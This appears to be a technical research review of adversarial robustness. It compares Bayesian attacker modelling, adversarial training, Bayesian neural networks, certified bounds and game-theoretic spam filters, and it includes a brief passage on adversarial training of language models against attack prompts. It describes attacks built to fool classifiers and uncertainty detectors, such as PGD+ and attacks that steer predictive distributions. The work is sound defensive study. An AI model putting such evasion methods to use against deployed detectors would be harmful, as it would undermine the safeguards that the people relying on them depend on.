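The adversarial-training baseline is weak because it was trained on one-step attacks, with half of each batch clean, whereas standard adversarial training uses multi-step attacks. In the June 2026 revision of their paper, retitled *A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce and colleagues added a network trained on multi-step attacks. It reached 95% accuracy on clean digits, but its accuracy under PGD fell from 77% at distance 1 to 15% at distance 2. That drop would fit a network trained at distance 1, as the mixture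 was. Training at distance 2 would test adversarial training more fairly, because a defender who expected attacks at that distance would train against them.

The models' probabilities are less impressive than their accuracies. A model that always gave each of the ten digits a 10% chance would have an NLL of 2.30. Under PGD, every model in the table did worse than that, including the mixture. The online method did worse even on clean digits. It labelled 89% of them correctly, so it must have been extremely confident in some of its errors.

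*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) shows that attackers can also target the whole predictive distribution. One test in the benchmark used such attacks on a set of digits and pictures of clothing. The attacks made the network less accurate and less confident on the digits, but more confident on the clothing, which it should have rejected as unfamiliar. After the defender discarded the half of the images with the most uncertain predictions, the mixture and the half-clean learned attacker were the most accurate defences on the rest at every attack strength.

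### Regression and colour images

Arce and colleagues also tested small networks on three regression datasets: wine quality, building energy efficiency and California house prices. The table gives the root-mean-square error on clean data and under PGD at distance 2.

| Model | Wine | Energy | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.75 → 15.19 | 2.32 → 8.55 | 0.20 → 0.43 |
| Adversarial training | 0.76 → 6.46 | 2.41 → 6.26 | 0.31 → 1.69 |
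| Mixture | 0.74 → 1.09 | 2.27 → 2.93 | 0.23 → 0.52 |
| Learned attacker, half clean | 0.79 → 0.90 | 2.25 → 3.71 | 0.33 → 0.41 |
| Time of use, online | 1.11 → 1.11 | 2.96 → 3.19 | 0.44 → 0.44 |

On the wine and energy datasets, the mixture and the learned attacker prevented most of the damage from attacks, with almost no loss of performance on clean data. They also kept the predicted probabilities reasonable. On wine, the negative log-likelihood under the PGD attack was 149 for the undefended network, 23 with adversarial training, 1.8 for the mixture and 1.3 for the learned attacker.

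The California results are much less favourable. Under PGD, the mixture's error was higher than the undefended network's. The learned attacker's was only slightly lower, and its error on clean data was much higher. Under PGD+, an attack that also targets the model's uncertainty, both did better than the undefended network. The online method's error hardly changed under attack on any of the three datasets, but the same would be true of a model whose predictions depended little on its inputs, and the online method's error on clean data was the highest in the table.

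The 2026 revision adds experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. After training at distance 1, the mixture classified 79% of images correctly under PGD at distance 2, compared with 73% for adversarial training and 44% for an undefended network. With ResNet-18, a deeper network, the mixture scored 53% and adversarial training only 5%. The ResNet-18 comparison is weak evidence, because adversarial training had failed to learn the task and classified only 41% of clean images correctly.

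The CIFAR-10 attack also seems to have been weak. On digits, replacing the one-step attack with 50-step PGD cut the undefended network's accuracy from 32% to 6%. On CIFAR-10, switching to multi-step PGD cut it only from 45% to 44%, and the adversarially trained network was slightly more accurate against PGD than against the one-step attack. PGD probably failed to find the most harmful changes, in which case the CIFAR-10 figures overstate the robustness of all the models.

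## Is adversarial training a special case of the Bayesian treatment?

Adversarial training fits a model to the worst perturbation within a set distance of each example, whereas the robust posterior averages over all the attacks a defender considers possible. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* presents a proof that adversarial training is a limiting case of the robust posterior. This would make every defender who uses adversarial training a Bayesian with extreme beliefs about her attacker. The algebra is correct, but the attacker the proof ends with doesn't fit the probability model it assumes at the start.

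### From the robust posterior to the min-max formula

Up to a constant, the logarithm of the robust posterior is

log p(θ) + Σᵢ log E[ p(yᵢ|x',θ) ], with x' drawn from the channel p(x'|xᵢ,θ)

Let the loss L(θ,x,y) be −log p(y|x,θ). The proof then makes three substitutions:

1. The channel puts all its probability on one point xᵢ*, the input within distance ε of xᵢ that has the highest loss. The average then has a single term, and its logarithm is −L(θ,xᵢ*,yᵢ).
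2. The defender keeps only the mode of the posterior, the single most probable θ.
3. The prior is flat, so log p(θ) is a constant and drops out.

Maximising what remains is the same as solving

min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖x' − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x', yᵢ)

which is adversarial training. ∎

A defender can make only some of these substitutions. If she uses a normal prior instead of a flat one, she gets adversarial training plus the usual penalty on large weights. If she keeps a distribution over θ, she gets something like *Adv-BNN* (2018), which trains a Bayesian neural network with the ordinary variational objective but replaces the training inputs with worst-case ones. Neither change accounts for uncertainty about the attack, which requires giving up the first substitution.

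The proof plugs in extreme values and doesn't take a limit, but the worst case can also be reached as a limit. Ding, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *How to beat a Bayesian adversary*, study an attacker who picks a point within distance ε at random, with density proportional to exp(γL), where L is the loss. At γ = 0 the attacker adds uniform noise, and as γ grows the attack concentrates on the worst points. (The paper gives γ = 0 for the worst case in one place, but its formulas put it at infinity.) Suppose a classifier gives label 1 the probability σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the input is 0, the true label is 1 and ε is 1. The loss is 0.69 without an attack. Under attack, the average loss is 0.73 at γ = 0 and 1.21 at γ = 10, and the worst-case loss is 1.31.

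Reaching the limit takes a much larger γ when inputs have many features, because most directions are nearly harmless. For an image with 784 pixels and a loss that rises by 1 over the full distance ε in the most harmful direction, an attacker with γ = 10 typically gets about 1% of the way to the worst point. Getting 90% of the way takes a γ of roughly 3,700. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, training against this attacker gave weaker protection overall than the standard optimisation-based defences.

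The second substitution also corresponds to a mathematical limit. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) gives the weights a density proportional to exp(−β × objective), where the objective is the adversarial loss plus a penalty on large weights. As β grows, the distribution concentrates on the weights that adversarial training would produce.

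### Logit pairing as a prior

With a different prior in the third step, Arce and colleagues obtain adversarial logit pairing. With f(x) for the network's logits, as before, the prior is

p(θ) ∝ exp( −λ Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ')‖² )

Its negative logarithm adds λ Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ')‖² to the loss, and this is the pairing penalty.

A prior should express what the defender believes before she sees the data, but this one depends on the training inputs. In general it also depends on their labels, because the label determines which alteration is worst. If the logit is wx, with a single weight w, an alteration of size ε changes it by wε, so for N training examples the prior is a normal distribution for w with variance 1/(2λNε²). With λ = ε = 1, its standard deviation is 0.07 for 100 examples and 0.007 for 10,000. Data normally outweigh a prior as they accumulate, but this prior tightens as the data grow.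 One can write almost any penalty as the negative logarithm of some "prior", so the result is little evidence of what users of logit pairing believe.

### Probabilities that don't sum to one

The larger problem is in the first substitution. Arce and colleagues define the channel as p(x'|x,θ), without the label, but the worst perturbation depends on the label.

Suppose a classifier has p(1|x) = σ(wx) with w = 1, and an attacker can change x = 0 by up to ε = 1. If the true label is 1, the worst alteration is x' = −1, and the classifier gives label 1 a probability of σ(−1), or about 0.27. If the true label is 0, the worst alteration is x' = 1, and label 0 also gets 0.27. The probabilities in a likelihood must sum to 1 over the possible labels, but these two sum to 0.54, so they don't form a likelihood.

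No channel that ignores the label can produce both. Whatever distribution it gives x', the classifier's probabilities sum to 1 at every x', so their averages do too. The two minima can sum to 1 only if the classifier gives the same prediction everywhere within distance ε. ∎

The missing probability also depends on the weight, so it isn't a constant that the defender can ignore:

| Weight w | Worst-case probability of each label at x = 0 | Sum |
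|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Small weights score better under adversarial training here because they keep the sum of the two labels' worst-case probabilities high. If the defender divides by that sum to get a proper likelihood, both labels get 0.5 whatever the weight, and this advantage disappears. At x = 2 and w = 1, the worst-case probabilities are 0.73 for label 1 and 0.05 for label 0. Normalising raises label 1 to 0.94, compared with 0.88 from the unprotected classifier, so it would make the model more confident than ignoring the attack would.

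*Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (Wicker, Chen and colleagues, 2021) builds its "robust likelihood" from the same minimum, averaged over a distribution of attack sizes, and calls the result "a well defined probability". The example contradicts this, because if the attack size is 0 or 1 with equal probability, each label gets 0.38 and the sum is 0.77 rather than 1.

Their method still works as a training objective. Finding the exact minimum for a neural network is NP-complete, so they pass the box of permitted inputs through the network layer by layer to obtain a lower bound that holds for every input in the box. For networks trained this way, they certified accuracies of up to 75% on MNIST and 73% on FashionMNIST, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. On CIFAR-10 they reached 50%, with changes of up to 1/255.

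*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) replaces the log-likelihood with an adversarial loss. This gives a Gibbs posterior, a distribution over parameters proportional to the prior times exp(−loss). It favours parameters that withstand attack, but it isn't the Bayesian posterior for any model of how the labels arose. The paper notes that inserting the worst case before normalising would give a true likelihood, but that this doesn't immediately lead to a tractable loss.

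### Letting the attack depend on the label

Real attackers usually know the label. A spammer, for example, knows that his message is spam. Gallego and colleagues therefore use a channel p(x'|x,y) in their 2020 preprint. Does conditioning on the label repair the proof?

The attacker's alteration can't depend on the label unless the rest of the training model changes too. That model generates the label from the altered input, with probability p(y|x',θ), so the dependence would be circular. In the example, the attacker changes 0 to −1 when the label is 1 and to 1 when the label is 0. Someone who knows that the original input was 0 and sees −1 can therefore be certain that the label is 1, but the classifier gives that label a probability of 27%.

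The defender can remove the circularity by assuming that the label exists before the attack. This assumption is realistic and gives a coherent model, but an unaltered training pair then has the ordinary likelihood p(y|x,θ). The attack matters only when she receives x', so the protection applies when she uses the classifier.

Another option is to simulate a fixed attack on the training data and fit the model to the altered pairs. The likelihood is then an ordinary likelihood for data generated under attack. Adversarial training instead computes new attacks whenever θ changes, so it evaluates each θ on different data.

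The gap also exists outside the limiting case. Most of the channels Arce and colleagues tested, including the learned attacker, use the true label. Those experiments are evidence about useful training objectives, but not strictly about the robust posterior the theory defines.

### The least favourable attacker

An older result in statistical decision theory links worst-case and Bayesian choices. Under suitable conditions, the minimax rule, which minimises the worst-case expected loss, is a Bayes rule for a least favourable prior. A prior is least favourable if the lowest expected loss achievable under it is at least as high as under any other prior.

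In the one-word spam example, the defender's best accuracy is lowest, at 60%, when q is anywhere from 1/3 to 8/9, so every q in this range is least favourable. When q is strictly between these two values, the best filter passes every message, as the worst-case defender does.

Although a minimax rule is a Bayes rule for a least favourable prior, a Bayes rule for such a prior need not be minimax. At q = 1/3, flagging mail without the word is also right 60% of the time, so it too is a Bayes rule for a least favourable prior. But it isn't minimax, because its accuracy falls to 36% if every spammer adds the word.

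A similar result holds for attacks that move inputs by up to ε. Pydi and Jog proved in 2021 that, for classification error and data with a density, it makes no difference whether the classifier or the attacker commits first. Frank and Niles-Weed extended this to losses used in training and to more general data in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022). The attacker's best commitment is a pair of distributions of altered inputs, one for each class.

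The proof in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) that a minimax classifier is also Bayes-optimal against this pair is short:

worst-case error of the minimax classifier ≥ its error against the pair ≥ the lowest possible error against the pair

The minimax theorem makes the first and last quantities equal, so the middle one equals both. ∎

This attacker uses the label but doesn't react to θ, so his altered data have an ordinary likelihood. That avoids both flaws in the limiting-case proof. In the theorem, however, the defender can choose any classifier, while a real network can represent only some functions. Ding and colleagues point out that the training problem for networks has no saddle-point structure, so the order of moves can matter. So one can't say in general that a particular adversarially trained network is the Bayes-optimal answer to some attacker.

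A Bayesian can fairly object that passing all mail is the right choice for someone who expects between a third and eight ninths of spammers to add the word. A defender with good evidence that only 10% do loses 8.4 percentage points of accuracy by passing everything. The worst-case defender can reply that she has no belief about q. She is guaranteed 60% accuracy whatever q is, and she doesn't have to adopt a prior just because it would justify her filter.

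Her guarantee still depends on an assumption about what attackers can do. A bound for alterations up to size 1 gives no assurance at size 2, and choosing the size is a judgement about the attacker. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't guarantee the bound, because PGD may miss the worst alteration. Certified methods, such as that of Wicker and colleagues, guarantee it for the inputs they check.

### Bayesian Adversarial Learning

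An earlier attempt to combine the two approaches treated both players as random. Ye and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, objected that standard defences rely on a "point estimate" of the worst-case loss and may fail against a stronger attacker. Their method alternates between drawing model parameters θ and drawing an altered dataset D̃:

p(θ|D̃) ∝ exp( −L(D̃;θ) ) p(θ)

p(D̃|θ,D) ∝ exp( L(D̃;θ) − α c(D̃,D) )

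Here D is the original dataset, c is the cost of altering it and α is the weight on that cost. Drawing each variable in turn given the other is Gibbs sampling, which normally converges to the joint distribution with those two conditionals, but in this case no such joint distribution exists.

A game with two models and two datasets shows that the learner's and attacker's formulas can't both come from one joint distribution. Suppose the loss is 0 if the model suits the dataset and 1 if it doesn't, with equal priors and no alteration costs. Under the learner's formula, the suitable model has probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Under the attacker's formula, the unsuitable dataset has the same probability. The chance that the model suits the dataset is therefore 73% under the first formula and 27% under the second, but a joint distribution can give it only one value.

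He, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modelling and Monte Carlo Inference for GAN*, proved the general case for generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data and another tries to tell them from real data. Suppose a joint distribution exists. It equals p(D̃) p(θ|D̃) and also p(θ) p(D̃|θ). Multiplying these two expressions cancels exp(−L) against exp(L), so the square of the joint distribution is a function of θ times a function of D̃. The two variables must therefore be independent. But then p(θ|D̃) can't depend on D̃, which requires L(D̃;θ) to be a sum a(D̃) + b(θ). With such a loss, altering the data would hurt every model equally and could never change which one is best. ∎

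Arce and colleagues give a similar proof for Ye and Zhu's method, but stress that their criticism is formal and doesn't judge how well the algorithm works. The sampler may still stabilise. In the game above, each model ends up with probability one half, but the pair matches 73% of the time after the learner moves and 27% after the attacker does. But when Xi'an (2018), in *Bayesian GANs [#2]* simulated a very simple generative adversarial network with the same kind of conditionals, the draws never stabilised and eventually overflowed or got stuck. That simulation used flat priors, which may have contributed.

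One referee in the NIPS reviews of *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (2018) noted that the paper didn't analyse the joint posterior. The same referee judged the method slightly better than other defences on pictures of clothing and traffic signs, while another saw slightly worse results for small attacks.

Ding and colleagues avoid the inconsistency because only their attacker draws at random. The defender minimises her average loss, whose gradient is

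E[∇L] + γ Cov(L, ∇L)

with ∇ taken with respect to θ. The second term accounts for the way the attacker's distribution shifts when she changes her model.

### Training against distributions of attacks

More recent methods are uncertain about one part of the attack and take the worst case over the rest. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) draws the attack size ε from a distribution P and minimises

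E over (x,y) of E over ε ~ P of max over x' within ε of x of the loss

This resembles Wicker and colleagues' approach, but it averages losses instead of probabilities. The network's decision rule also depends on ε, so someone has to supply a value for ε when the network is in use.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) relaxes the worst case by letting the classifier fail on a small share ρ of the possible perturbations. Lowering ρ makes trained classifiers more robust to attack and less accurate on clean data. Allowing some failures makes sense when disturbances are accidental, but an attacker will look for the perturbations that cause those failures.

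Distributionally robust optimisation puts the limit on the data as a whole:

min over θ of max over Q near P of E_Q[ L(θ,x,y) ]

where P is now the distribution of the data. A common measure of nearness is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn P into Q. With an average budget of 0.1, an attacker can move every input by 0.1, or a tenth of them by 1 and leave the rest alone. Standard adversarial training with a limit of 0.1 would allow only the first.

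In the spam example, a comparable limit would be that at most 20% of spammers add the word to messages that lack it. Flagging word-free mail is then right at least 64.8% of the time, compared with 60% for letting all mail through. The worst case within the limit is q = 0.2, so this defender chooses the same filter as a Bayesian who forecasts 0.2. She needs only an upper bound on q, though she needs some evidence for that bound.

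*Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025), which trains networks to hedge financial risks, treats a direct search over distributions as intractable and approximates the worst distribution from the loss's sensitivity to small changes. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) instead searches over maps that move the training examples, and tests this on CIFAR-10 and on control tasks with uncertain physical parameters.

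For language models, *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) perturbs the numerical representations of the training text, then gives more weight to the examples with the highest losses so that rare but serious failures don't disappear in the average. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) uses a diffusion model to generate a wider range of prompts for adversarial training. In one comparison, attacks succeeded 18% of the time against its model and 75% to 93% of the time against models trained with other adversarial methods. Both methods use a distribution over training examples or prompts, but neither includes a forecast of what attackers want or what resources an attack requires.

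## Are Bayesian neural networks robust without a model of the attacker?

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, and ARA adds a distribution over what the attacker does to the input. Several papers have claimed that the distribution over the weights is enough to protect a network.

Clean data reduces a defender's uncertainty about her model but not her uncertainty about the attacker. In the one-word spam filter, a defender with a billion clean emails knows almost exactly how often "meeting" occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, but she still knows nothing about q, the probability that a spammer adds the word. A Bayesian neural network with no model of the attacker can therefore be robust only if averaging over the weights happens to cancel the effect of an attack.

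### Why averaging might help

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argued in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that the loss gradients an attacker would follow cancel when averaged over the posterior. Real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. With unlimited data and a large enough network, training drives the loss to zero everywhere on that part, so only directions that lead off it can raise the loss. The data don't determine the gradient in those directions, so for any weights that give a particular gradient, other weights fit the data equally well and give the opposite one. If the posterior gives both sets of weights the same probability, their gradients average to zero, and FGSM or PGD has no direction to follow.

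A linear model shows the idea. Suppose the prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is 0 in all the training data. Ordinary training starts from a random w₂, say 3, and never changes it, so an attacker who raises x₂ by 0.5 moves the prediction by 1.5. For a Bayesian, the posterior for w₂ is still the prior. If that has mean 0 and variance 1, the attack doesn't move her average prediction at all, but it adds 0.25 to the variance. This is the basis of a related claim, which Smith and Gal made in 2018, that high uncertainty can expose altered inputs. (An ordinary model with a penalty on large weights would also resist this attack, because the penalty shrinks w₂ to 0.)

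The 2020 proof showed that opposite weights exist, but not that they balance in the posterior. The same six researchers later called that result a conjecture. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) proved it for infinitely wide networks whose data lie on a flat subspace, as in the linear example. The theorem requires the exact posterior and covers only gradient-based attacks. It also concerns only the gradient at the original input, and a loss that is flat there can still be high a short distance away.

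The experiments seemed to go further than the theorem. Carbone and colleagues trained some networks on MNIST digits with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow sampling method that approaches the exact posterior, and others with variational inference, which is faster. Under PGD attacks, the HMC network classified 97% of the digits correctly and the variational network 93.8%.

Their own test with random noise should have raised doubts about the PGD results, because noise of the same size cut the HMC network's accuracy to 85%. The worst alteration within a limit does at least as much harm as a random one, so the network's true robust accuracy was at most about 85%, and PGD had missed some harmful alterations.

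### Errors in the attack code

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the published code and found three problems:

- The attack applied the softmax function, which turns a network's scores into probabilities, to outputs that were already probabilities. With ten classes, this turns a prediction of 100% into one of 23%, which weakens the attack.
- Some scores were so large that the calculation overflowed, which left many images with a gradient of exactly zero.
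- The code averaged the gradients of the sampled networks instead of taking the gradient for their averaged prediction.

After they fixed these, accuracy under PGD fell from the reported 97% to 2.19% for HMC, and from 93.8% to 0.07% for variational inference.

The corrections may not account for the whole drop, because Carbone and colleagues allowed changes of 0.1 per pixel and 15 attack steps, while the re-run allowed 0.3 and used 40 steps. At the 0.1 limit, Bortolussi and colleagues reported 86.4% for HMC, 50.8% for variational inference and 33.4% for an ordinary network. But they still averaged gradients, which weakens only the attack on the Bayesian networks. They also found that Bayesian networks did better against an attack that estimates gradients from queries, which is stronger evidence. Feng and colleagues, though, found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks at smaller limits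 in their own tests.

Smith and Gal's detection result had different faults. Their code clipped noisy images to the range 0 to 1 although the pixels ran from 0 to 255, so these images all looked alike and the network classified them with very high confidence. The network also used statistics of each test batch, and clean, noisy and attacked images came in separate batches. With these errors corrected, uncertainty detected attacks no better than chance.

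### What the attack should target

A Bayesian defender acts on the average prediction of the sampled networks, so an attacker has to change that average. If he instead averages the networks' losses, he optimizes a different and usually worse objective.

Suppose three sampled networks give the true label probabilities p of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001. Their average is 0.6, so with two classes the prediction is still right. The attacker needs to change the outputs of the two networks he hasn't fooled. But the gradient of −log p with respect to a network's score is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.1 for each of those two and 0.999 for the third. If the scores are equally sensitive to the input, the network he has already fooled contributes 83% of the total when he averages the gradients.

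The gradient of the averaged prediction multiplies each term by p:

∇( −log p̄ ) = Σₛ (pₛ / Σₖ pₖ) ∇( −log pₛ )

where p̄ is the average of the pₛ. The fooled network now supplies about 0.6%, and the attack concentrates on the other two.

Other positive results come from attacks that were not aimed at this target. *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) found Bayesian networks much more robust, but the attacks were built against an ordinary network. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) compares priors on breast cancer data and finds that networks with the usual Gaussian prior are the least robust. It applies FGSM to each of 100 sampled networks separately, so the result describes the individual networks and not the prediction a doctor would receive.

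### Bayesian and ordinary networks compared

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks and attacked the averaged prediction with 40-step PGD. The attacker knew the model and could sample from its posterior. All the networks were more than 92% accurate on clean images. The table shows their percentage accuracy under attack. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Training method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
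|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.1 | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| HMC | 0.6 | 6.7 | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.5 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Variational, over weights | 0.6 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Variational, over functions | 0.6 | 5.5 | 5.2 |

On the first two datasets, the ordinary network did slightly better than every Bayesian one. The HMC network had only about 100,000 parameters because HMC takes too much computation for larger networks, so a large network with a nearly exact posterior remains untested.

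In the digit benchmark of *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, the undefended network that failed under PGD was also Bayesian.

### Uncertainty as an alarm

Even if attacks change the predicted label, a defender may still hope to detect them. The usual detector rejects an input if the prediction averaged over the sampled networks has high entropy, meaning that its probability is spread over several classes. This happens when the networks favor different classes or when each network spreads its own probability over several.

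Feng and colleagues designed PGD+ to defeat such a detector. It uses 40 steps to change the predicted label and another 40 to lower the entropy, always staying within the permitted distance of the original image. The entropy steps don't require knowing the true label.

They tested the detector on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. It discarded the most uncertain images first, and its score was the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over rejection rates from 0 to 99%. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, a random one 50%, and one that discarded every clean image first 12.5%. Under PGD+, HMC scored 60% on MNIST and the other methods scored 18% to 27%. On FashionMNIST, HMC scored 41% and the others 24% to 29%. On CIFAR-10, all the methods tested scored about 20%.

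Only HMC on MNIST did better than chance. For the other methods, even plain PGD, which ignores uncertainty, brought the score below 40%, so the networks were typically more certain about attacked images than about clean ones. This is probably because the sampled networks learned from the same data and share many mistakes. An attack that drives the average probability of the true label towards zero finds inputs on which the networks agree and are wrong. This couldn't happen in the linear example, because moving x₂ always increased the disagreement.

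### Steering the whole prediction

In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce and colleagues give the attacker more specific aims than causing an error. In a point attack, he wants the expected value of some quantity g, such as a price or a quality score, to come as close as possible to a target G:

minimise ( E[g(x',y)] − G )² over all x' within distance ε of x

The gradient of this is a product of two averages over the posterior predictive distribution. The attacker estimates each average from a separate set of random draws, because using the same draws for both would bias the gradient estimate.

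In a distribution attack, the attacker picks a target distribution π_A for the outcome and chooses the altered input x' to minimise KL( π_A ‖ p(y|x',T) ). This can make the model's predictions overconfident or needlessly uncertain. The gradient contains a ratio of averages, so estimating it without bias requires a more elaborate sampling scheme.

Bayesian linear regression has an exact solution for the point attack. The mean prediction for input x is μ·x, where μ is the posterior mean of the coefficients. Moving x by a distance ε can change this by at most ε‖μ‖, and the best direction is along μ. Take μ = (−1, 2), whose length is 2.24, and x = (0.5, 0), for which the model predicts −0.5. The attacker wants it to predict 3. With ε = 0.2, he can raise the prediction by 0.45, to −0.05, by changing x to (0.41, 0.18). To reach 3 he has to go to (−0.2, 1.4), a distance of 1.57. (The paper reports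 reaching 1.9 at a distance of about 0.2 in a simulation with these coefficients, which its own formula rules out.)

This solution does not depend on the posterior's spread. The attack works exactly as well as it would against an ordinary regression with coefficients μ, so uncertainty about the coefficients does not protect the mean prediction.

The spread does affect the predictive variance, σ² + xᵀΛ⁻¹x, where σ² is the noise variance and Λ⁻¹ is the posterior covariance of the coefficients. With 700 training examples, two independent standard normal features and σ² = 1, the second term is about ‖x‖²/700. To quadruple the variance, an attacker would have to move x about 46 units from the origin. A large training set therefore makes the model's uncertainty hard to increase, but an attacker can still easily move the mean.

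Arce and colleagues also attacked linear regressions on real data, aiming to move the mean prediction to twice the average outcome. At ε = 0.5, the typical gap between the mean prediction and this target fell from 5.94 to 1.39 for wine quality, from 5.96 to 3.52 for the heating load of buildings, and from 2.27 to 0.025 for California house prices. For house prices, the gap was already down to 0.36 at ε = 0.2.

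They then imagined a winery that reports slightly false measurements to a rating agency, which uses a Bayesian network with three hidden neurons. An alteration of size 0.5 raised the wine's expected value from 1.4 to the target of 3. A distribution attack of size 0.7 raised the predicted probability that the wine's quality exceeds 7.5 from almost zero to over 90%.

A small Bayesian network was normally confident about images of handwritten digits and uncertain about images of letters, which were not in its training data. Attacks of size 0.5 nearly erased this difference. Lowering the network's confidence on digits was easier than raising it on letters.

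### When the attacker knows less

Arce and colleagues repeated the winery attack with several kinds of grey-box attacker. One who knew the data but not the network's architecture did almost as well as one who knew everything. The others ended up at these typical distances from the target value at ε = 0.5:

| What the attacker has | Distance from target |
|---|---|
| The 7 most predictive of 11 features | 0.43 |
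| A third of the training data | 0.73 |
| The 7 least predictive features | 1.36 |

The last attack reduced the distance by only about 15% from its pre-attack value of about 1.6. The paper nevertheless calls even this attack reasonably effective.

Secrecy helped more in a simulated linear regression, where the attacker had a different dataset from the same source and assumed a different prior. His point attacks were as effective as white-box attacks up to about ε = 0.3 but less effective beyond that, and he never succeeded in increasing the model's uncertainty. In the winery example, most distribution attacks still worked when the attacker had less information. The protection secrecy gives a defender appears to depend on the model and on what the attacker is trying to change.

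### Certified bounds

A certificate can prove that a network is robust for the inputs it covers, whereas failed attacks can't. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) distinguish two properties in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior withstands every permitted alteration. Decision robustness means that the decision based on the averaged prediction withstands every such alteration.

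Averaging networks that make different mistakes can give a robust prediction even when no single network is robust. Suppose each of ten sampled networks is fooled by one alteration, and these alterations are all different. If a network gives the true label a probability of 0.9 normally and 0.01 when fooled, the average probability never falls below 0.81.

To certify a decision, Wicker and colleagues divide the possible weights into boxes and compute bounds on the output that hold for every weight in a box and every permitted input. They then average the bounds using the posterior probability of each box. For one picture of a speed-limit sign, they proved that the probability of the correct class stays above 0.81 for all changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. Feng and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

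*When to Trust AI* (2023), an overview of certification, concluded that such methods didn't scale beyond small networks. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, have since computed bounds up to 40% tighter on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though tighter bounds only show more of a network's existing robustness and don't add to it. Wicker and colleagues had to combine Bayesian inference with adversarial training to get useful certificates for their larger traffic-sign networks, which had 471,000 parameters. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* likewise finds that, in linear regression, a posterior built from an adversarial loss withstands attacks better than the ordinary posterior.

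## Does modelling the attacker help against one who knows the defence?

Uncertainty about a network's weights gives little protection against an attacker who knows the network. Modelling the attacker adds information, but it has a similar problem if he knows the finished defence. Suppose a defender forecasts how spammers will try to get past her current filter and builds a new filter around that forecast. A white-box attacker then studies the new filter and chooses whatever gets past it, which may be different from what worked before, so her forecast is out of date as soon as she acts on it. Forecasting his reply and rebuilding the filter doesn't solve this, because he can study the next filter too.

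The defender is therefore the leader in a Stackelberg game, and she should judge each filter by how it performs after his reply.

In the one-word spam example, spammers can add the word to messages that lack it. A filter that flags only mail with the word falls to 28% accuracy once spammers know the rule. One that flags only mail without the word falls to 36% if adding the word is free. A filter that passes all mail stays at 60% whatever spammers know.

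The general ARA procedure can account for an attacker who knows the defence. Its forecast p_D(a|d) depends on the defender's decision d, so she has a separate forecast for each filter she might choose. ACRA uses a single forecast for all of them, based on the undefended filter's estimate of how suspicious messages are. This shortcut saves much computation, but it assumes that spammers don't find out about the new filter.

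### What uncertainty about costs can do

Suppose a spammer gains 1 from a delivered message and loses c by adding the word. The defender considers every value of c between 0 and 1 equally likely. She announces that she will flag mail without the word with probability s and pass all mail with it.

An unaltered message gets through with probability 1 − s. An altered one always gets through, but is worth only 1 − c to him. He therefore adds the word if c is less than s, and for the defender this has probability s. So q = s, and her expected accuracy is the sum of three parts:

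- 0.36 for legitimate mail with the word, which she always passes
- 0.24(1 − s) for legitimate mail without it
- 0.36(1 − q)s for the spam she catches

With q = s, this comes to

0.6 + 0.12s − 0.36s²

The slope of the accuracy is 0.12 − 0.72s, so accuracy peaks at 0.61 when s = 1/6. Also flagging some of the mail that contains the word would only lower it. This peak is one percentage point better than passing everything, but no filter without randomness achieves even that gain against spammers who know the filter.

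ACRA cannot produce this filter, because its forecast is fixed before the rule is chosen. For a fixed q, the accuracy is 0.6 + (0.12 − 0.36q)s, which is linear in s, so flagging either all word-free mail or none is always best. Flagging a sixth of it is best only because q rises with s.

The defender also has to keep to the defence she announced. When a sixth of spammers add the word, she could raise her accuracy to 66% by flagging all mail without it, but the gain would last only until the spammers noticed.

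Better information about c would help her more. If she knew c, she could flag word-free mail with a probability just below c. No spammer would then add the word, and she would be right with probability 0.6 + 0.12c. For c = 0.5 this is 66%, compared with 60% in the equilibrium with simultaneous moves. Announcing the filter helps her here because it discourages the spammer from adding the word.

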